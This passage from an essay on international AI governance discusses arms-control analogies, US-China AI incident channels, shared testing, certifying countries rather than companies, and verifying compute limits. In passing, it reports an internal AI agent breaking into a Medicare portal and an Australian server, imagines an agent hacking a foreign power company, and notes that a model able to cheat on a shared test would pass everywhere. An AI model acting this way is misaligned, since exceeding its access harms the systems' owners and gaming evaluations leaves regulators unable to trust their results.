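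Restraint is still possible when a technology is highly valuable. Most countries that could build nuclear weapons haven't, even though the weapons are extremely valuable to an army. Many of those countries received something in return, such as an ally's protection or some assurance that their neighbours weren't building a bomb either. An uncoordinated AI law gives foreign governments no such protection or assurance.

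It is harder to judge whether a dangerous AI project could be kept secret. The largest AI data centres are too big to hide, but so were many Soviet weapons sites, which could pass for ordinary research institutes or factories. From outside, a data centre training a dangerous model looks much like one serving customers. The number of people involved may be a better safeguard. A defector exposed the Soviet programme, and an AI company's employees can resign and speak publicly without fleeing the country. California's SB 53 protects some of those who do, but a military project in a closed society would be much harder to expose.

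NTI's *What Is Safeguards Effectiveness?* lists three things that help make an arms control agreement viable: detecting a significant violation, detecting it in time, and responding to it. The biological weapons treaty did badly on all three. The defector arrived 14 years after it took effect, and his evidence still didn't get inspectors into the military laboratories.

AI would leave much less time to catch violations. If open-weight models are only about four months behind the best models, a violation that inspectors discovered after a year could already have made a dangerous capability available to the public.

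In frontier AI development, the high cost of entry favours restraint more than any other condition does. Once someone publishes a dangerous model, controlling its use would be more like preventing gene-edited pregnancies, because authorities would have to watch many small laboratories or clinics and could not be certain of stopping them all.

Like the conditions that seemed to help other rules spread, these are hypotheses drawn from a few well-known cases.

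### Restraint when nobody follows

Closing the American biological weapons programme removed any chance that it would have an accident like the Soviet anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk. Suppose each programme had a 1% annual chance of a serious accident, and the Soviet Union was going to triple its risk whatever the Americans did. The combined risk would have risen from about 2% to 4% without Nixon's decision, but only to 3% with it. The decision would have made the world a percentage point safer than it otherwise would have been, although one could reasonably say restraint failed because the danger still grew.

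A country can also establish a norm that has some effect even when others break it. The Soviet Union lied about its biological weapons programme instead of defending it, and the treaty gave American and British leaders a clear basis for demanding that the programme end. China punished He Jiankui partly because scientists around the world condemned what he had done. But a norm can create false confidence. Governments that believed everyone had given up biological weapons had less reason to prepare for an attack.

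A temporary halt can also give people time to study and manage the risks. The virus research pause lasted three years and ended with a new review process, which might not have existed otherwise. Bans on gene-edited pregnancies give scientists time to find out whether the method damages other parts of the DNA before many more gene-edited children are born.

The domestic benefit of restraint is harder to see with AI. Closing a laboratory that makes dangerous viruses makes the people living nearby safer immediately, but a country that restrains its own AI developers still faces the risks from models built elsewhere. Even if the total risk fell by just as much, voters would see little evidence of it.

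## How much coordination would change the result?

A government that restrains its AI developers without an agreement can't know what foreign developers will do with the extra time. The earlier race example gives a rough idea of how much an agreement might help. The leader had an 80% chance of finishing first and a 4% risk of causing a catastrophe if it did, while its rival's risk was 8%. Suppose a law halves the leader's risk but also slows it down, which without an agreement cuts its chance of finishing first to 60%.

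| What the governments do | Leader's chance of being first | Leader's risk | Rival's risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 4% | 8% | 4.8% |
| The leader's government acts alone | 60% | 2% | 8% | 4.4% |
| The rival slows down too, but takes no more care | 80% | 2% | 8% | 3.2% |
| Both adopt the same law | 80% | 2% | 4% | 2.4% |

Acting alone lowers the total by 0.4 percentage points, and acting together lowers it by 2.4. More than half of the extra gain comes from slowing the rival down, even if the rival is as careless as before. If the rival signs an agreement and then cheats, the total is 4.4% again. But a government that trusts its partner may accept a longer delay. If the longer delay reduced the leader's chance to 50% and the rival cheated, the total would be 5.0%, which is worse than having no law.

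In this example, an agreement between two governments is enough, so the weakness is the lack of coordination, not the small number of governments. If millions of people can use a dangerous ability, an agreement between even two very large countries would not be enough.

### Many authorities or one?

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom thought governments were wrong to wait for a global climate treaty. In *A Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change* (2009), she defended polycentric governance, in which many partly independent authorities act at different levels with no single centre. Cutting emissions often has local benefits, such as lower heating bills or cleaner air, so people have some reason to act even without a treaty. Different places can try different policies and learn from the results. People are also more willing to do their share when they trust others to do theirs,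 and that trust is easier to build in small groups.

Ostrom didn't think this would happen automatically. She listed leakage, inconsistent policies, poor certification and free riding among the problems.

Her argument about experiments fits some AI rules well. New York's deadline for reporting incidents will be shorter than California's, so other governments can find out whether it produces faster warnings or just worse reports. They can't compare laws meant to prevent a global catastrophe in this way. Trust is also harder to build, because outsiders can't easily see whether an AI developer is being careful.

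In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) use lessons from trade, environmental and security agreements to examine the case for a central body. A central body can have more political power than scattered ones, and it saves governments from paying for many overlapping organisations. This matters most to small countries, which can't send experts to a dozen sets of talks. But a central body can be slow to set up and hard to change. It also has to choose between strict rules that few countries accept and weak rules that many accept.

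Trade talks can take longer when more governments take part. Governments finished the first round under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade within a year in 1947, while the Uruguay Round, with more than 120 participants, took more than seven years. Cihon and colleagues conclude that a well-designed central body could help, but that locking in a bad one might be worse than fragmentation.

Governments can change their approach over time. Suppose a shared risk causes 100 units of expected harm a year. A regional law would cut that to 90, and a treaty that takes six years to negotiate would cut it to 50.

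| Policy over ten years | Total harm |
|---|---|
| Regional law only | 900 |
| Wait six years for the treaty | 800 |
| Regional law now, treaty after six years | 740 |

Starting with the regional law is best unless it delays the treaty by more than 18 months. Each year of delay loses 40 units, so a longer delay would outweigh the law's advantage. The law could cause such a delay if voters decide the problem is solved, or if companies use a weak rule as an argument against a stronger one, as airlines have done with CORSIA. But it could also bring the treaty forward by showing that the rule works.

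### Telling each other about accidents

Governments can start by sharing information, even if they don't agree on how to regulate AI. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, he and Donald Trump agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold regular talks. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence".

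Neither the US nor China has published a definition of an incident. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether the term would include a stolen model or a market crash, and who would answer on each side. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

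Governments can use a channel to share only what they know. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each country would first have to make its large AI companies report serious incidents, and then agree with the other on a threshold for passing reports on. A channel would therefore give regional reporting laws a use they don't have alone, but the laws have gaps. OpenAI didn't discover the Medicare breach for 54 days, so Washington couldn't have warned Canberra in that time, however good the channel was. Even after the discovery, California's law probably wouldn't have required a report, because nobody was hurt.

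#### Accident or attack?

If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company, Chinese officials might think the American government had sent it. An assurance that it was an accident would be weak evidence, because a government that had ordered the attack would say the same. A fast warning would be more convincing, because it would let the company fix the vulnerability, which an attacker wouldn't want.

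Suppose Chinese officials initially think there is a 30% chance that a break-in is deliberate. They expect the American government to call within a day after 80% of accidents but only 20% of deliberate attacks. If the call comes, their estimate falls to about 10%. If it doesn't, their estimate rises to about 63%. These invented figures show how a channel for such calls could backfire. If a developer fails to notice its own accident, its government won't know to call, and officials who expected a quick call will be more likely to think the break-in was deliberate.

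Logs of what the agent did would be better evidence than a call, but sharing them might also expose how the model works or where the victim's defences are weak. Triolo thinks how long the channel lasts will depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

Officials also have to answer each other's calls. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

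#### What the November talks produced

American and Chinese officials held their first AI dialogue in September as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led it. The two sides planned another for November, and 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to Chinese state television, described three likely subjects in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. The first was how to classify risks and what counts as a severe loss of control. The second was which incidents to report, how quickly, and what should happen to a side that doesn't report them. The third was how to bring other countries into the discussion.

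Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed no major military operation should start without a human involved (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement contained this agreement. According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI under human control, but Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the account mentions no specific limits on military systems.

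It isn't clear how much the new understanding between Trump and Xi on military AI adds. Presidents Biden and Xi had already agreed in 2024 that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding is broader, but a commander who approves a thousand targets in a minute would still count as "involved". Neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

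The formal dialogue was a separate meeting. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the two sides had confirmed it for 27 November. By early December there seems to have been no public report that the meeting had taken place or that an incident channel had started work. Officials may have met quietly or postponed the talks.

If the dialogue is tied to trade talks, a quarrel over rare earths could interrupt talks about rogue agents. The trade truce between the two countries is due to end on 10 January 2027, and they were already accusing each other of unfair treatment before a planned meeting between Trump and Xi in Miami on 14–15 December (Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي*). But the link could also help, because trade negotiators can offer concessions that AI safety officials mostly can't.

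Chris McGuire, a former American security official, thinks September's limited results may be close to the most the relationship can support. A reporting channel would still be worth having because it could stop an accident from turning into a military crisis, though it wouldn't make accidents less likely.

### Using the same tests

To make accidents less likely, governments have to influence what developers do beforehand. They currently don't even agree on which models need attention. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations is above the EU's threshold for its strictest duties but below California's.

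Government institutes have begun to work on shared tests. Nine countries and the EU launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. The members included the United States, Britain, Japan and Kenya, but not China. In 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Members have tested models together, partly to find out how much the results depend on the way each institute runs the test. Without that work, a model might pass in Tokyo and fail in London only because the two institutes used different software.

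Washington and Beijing may do something similar. Bessent said before the Shenzhen meeting that he expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Abiri, who disputes that regulation makes a country lose its lead, suggests in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

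Sharing a test has little downside, but exchanging results on a model's most dangerous abilities could help the other side's army. A common test also has a weakness Ostrom would have recognised. If every institute uses it, a model that can cheat on it will pass everywhere, whereas an institute with its own methods might catch the problem.

### Accepting each other's approval

Once regulators trust each other's tests, they can stop repeating them. If five governments each require a two-month evaluation and carry them out one after another, the developer waits ten months. In the race example, a developer with an eight-month lead could lose up to 7.2 months before the law did harm, so a single two-month evaluation would be fine but a ten-month wait would be too long. The regulators could also run their tests at the same time, but evaluation units as small as the EU's may not have the staff.

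American and European drug regulators already accept many of each other's factory inspections, which frees inspectors to visit factories in other countries.

Mutual recognition depends on every approved regulator doing its job. For years, aviation authorities around the world relied heavily on American certification of Boeing's aircraft. The American regulator had delegated much of the work on the 737 MAX to Boeing, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. China grounded the aircraft first, and the EU soon followed, before the United States did. European officials then insisted on reviewing the design themselves. An AI agreement would need a similar right to withdraw recognition quickly. Without it, coordination could make it easier for developers to avoid strict rules by seeking approval from the most lenient member.

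### Making trade depend on oversight

None of these arrangements gives a reluctant government much reason to join. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) try to supply one in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. They propose an international organisation that would certify countries instead of companies. It would work roughly as follows:

- Member governments agree on minimum standards for overseeing civilian AI.
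- Each government writes its own laws and licenses its own developers.
- The organisation checks whether those laws meet the standards and whether officials enforce them.
- Members refuse imports of AI products, and of goods made with AI, from countries that fail. They can also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips.

Certifying countries avoids the need for foreign inspectors to examine each company's models, which governments and developers would both resist. The approach has precedents in aviation, shipping and finance. The Financial Action Task Force, for example, assesses how well countries fight money laundering and publishes a list of those with serious weaknesses. Banks elsewhere then treat business with those countries more cautiously, so their governments have a reason to get off the list.

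The penalty works like the tariff in a climate club. As with the club, outsiders lose little by staying out if only a few small countries join at first. The penalty may also be hard to enforce, because a customs officer can identify a shipment of chips but not a car whose designers used an uncertified model.

The larger gap is that many of the dangers don't depend on trade. The agent that broke into Medicare's portal was an internal OpenAI system, so refusing to buy OpenAI's products would have affected it only if the company changed its behaviour to win back customers. The proposal also leaves out military AI, presumably because few governments would agree to have their weapons certified.

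### Limits that others can check

The most ambitious agreements would limit the development of dangerous systems, for example by banning training above some amount of computing power until researchers know how to do it safely. This is the step that could stop a race, but each side would need to know that the other was complying.

Yonadav Shavit (2023) describes one method in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* Chips in data centres would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, and the developer would keep a record of the whole training run. Inspectors would select some chips, and the developer would have to show that its records accounted for the snapshots on them. Inspectors would also need a reliable register of where the chips were.

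Suppose a country has 100,000 registered chips and secretly uses 1,000 of them for a banned training run. If inspectors check 300 chips at random, the chance that they find at least one of the 1,000 is:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

If better methods let the country do the same work with 100 chips, the chance drops to about 26%. If it uses chips that aren't in the register, the chance is zero. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips provided about a third of China's AI computing power, which suggests that a complete register would be hard to compile now.

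*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent layers of verification, so inspectors wouldn't have to rely on chips alone. The layers include security features in chips, separate monitoring devices and protection for whistleblowers. A cheating government would have to get past all six. But the researchers acknowledge that developers have yet to build or thoroughly test much of the technology.

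Chan calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Even if two governments signed one now, each would have few ways to check whether the other was complying.

### If the United States or China stays out

The missing country matters in different ways for each kind of coordination.

| Arrangement | Without the United States | Without China |
|---|---|---|
| Shared incident reports | Members depend on what American developers choose to tell them | Members don't hear about Chinese accidents, and China may mistake a foreign accident for an attack |
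| Common tests | Institutes may not get the most capable models before release | Institutes can test Chinese open-weight models only once everyone else can download them |
| Mutual recognition | Most frontier developers remain outside the system | Other developers save time, but Chinese ones are no safer |
| Conditions on trade | Members would have to refuse products that many of their own companies use | Members can block Chinese exports, but not systems built for China's own market or army |
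| Verified limits | Most of the world's AI computing power remains unlimited | American officials would fear being overtaken and probably leave |

Other countries can change this result by adopting the same rule. In the earlier example of EU rules, a developer gave up €100 million in profit in Europe to avoid a rule that would have cost it €120 million, and kept the €300 million it earned elsewhere. Suppose countries that account for €60 million of that €300 million also adopt the rule. Leaving Europe and these countries would reduce the developer's profit to €240 million. Using one compliant version everywhere would leave it with €270 million of the original €400 million, after €120 million in compliance costs and €10 million in lost profit elsewhere. The developer would therefore stay, and users in countries outside the coalition would get the safer version too.

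This is the main attraction of a coalition of middle powers, meaning countries such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and Canada that have money and expertise but few frontier developers. These countries could also share evaluators and pool evidence about incidents that each has only partly seen. But the larger market doesn't give them control over systems that aren't for sale. The example also includes only commercial losses, and the American government might respond to such a rule with tariffs.

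Some middle powers also control important suppliers. The Dutch and Chinese foreign ministers recently issued a joint statement supporting multilateral governance of military AI and a role for the UN, according to El Balad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي*. The Dutch minister also said the Netherlands decides its own export controls, and he objected to an American bill that would tighten limits on chipmaking equipment. The Netherlands could use ASML's position as a supplier of that equipment to bargain for safety rules, but that would mean confronting the United States, which it relies on for defence.

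Coordination might also begin with an American state. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told 玉渊谭天 that the federal government might be slow to cooperate with China and that California could try first, building trust and a framework for others to adopt. California regulates several of the most important AI companies, but it has no authority over export controls or military secrets, and the federal government already wants to stop states from regulating AI development.

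### What the UN can and can't do

The UN General Assembly set up two AI bodies in August 2025: a scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel has 40 experts and is to publish an annual report on the evidence without prescribing policy. The Global Dialogue has meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The two bodies could help small countries, which have few AI researchers, understand the risks, but neither can inspect developers or set binding rules.

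The United States voted against the panel's membership in February 2026. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had told the Security Council the previous September that his government rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. Around the time of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump also said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA. That same week, Fox News reported him saying that he and Xi both wanted regulations (Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*). The two statements are compatible if the regulations he wants are ones that each government writes for itself.

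China says it wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, alongside its talks with Washington (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)). In 2025 it also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. China gives up little by supporting the UN while the United States blocks anything binding there, so we can't tell from these statements whether Beijing would accept inspectors. However, Xi has called more consistently than Trump for keeping AI under human control. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" (Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026)).

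About twenty countries and the EU also called for human control of AI in autumn 2026. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI is already a binding treaty, but it deals with different problems. It opened for signature in September 2024 and requires members to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Because it excludes national defence and most research on systems that aren't yet in use, it usually wouldn't cover a dangerous internal test.

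#### The record on cyberattacks

Governments have been discussing rules for cyberspace at the UN since 1998, when Russia raised the subject. In 2015 a group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on 11 voluntary norms. Under these norms, for example, states shouldn't damage each other's critical infrastructure or knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyberattacks.

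The General Assembly called on its members to follow the norms on 23 December 2015. On the same day, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

The experts recommended in 2015 that governments name contacts for cyber incidents. The next round of expert talks collapsed in 2017, and rival groups of countries then set up two parallel processes. The UN didn't launch its global directory of contacts until 2024, and a permanent forum followed in 2026.

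The norms give victims a standard to cite when they accuse another state, and attacks might have been worse without them. But they include no inspections or penalties, and large states have found it easy to endorse them and carry on as before. The word "knowingly" would also cause trouble with AI, because in June 2026 the American government presumably didn't know that OpenAI's agent was inside an Australian server.

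AI negotiators could move faster than this, because an agreement among a few governments could cover most frontier development. Trump and Xi needed only one summit to agree on a channel that took the UN nine years, although their agreement doesn't mean the channel is operating.

### After a crisis

Some analysts, including some at Chatham House, think only a crisis will persuade the main powers to accept serious rules. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis.

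The Chernobyl disaster is a closer comparison. After the reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing publicly until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation. Five months later, countries including the Soviet Union adopted two conventions. The first requires governments to notify other countries of nuclear accidents that could affect them, and it came into force within weeks. The second, on helping each other in an emergency, came into force the following February.

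Negotiators could work that quickly partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had already published guidelines on notification and assistance, though governments had shown little interest in making them binding before the accident. The reporting rules in California and the EU, and anything American and Chinese officials put in writing about incidents, could be useful in the same way. However, the nuclear conventions covered only notification and assistance. The main international treaty on the safety of nuclear power plants took another eight years, and it still relies on governments reviewing each other's reports instead of on compulsory inspections.
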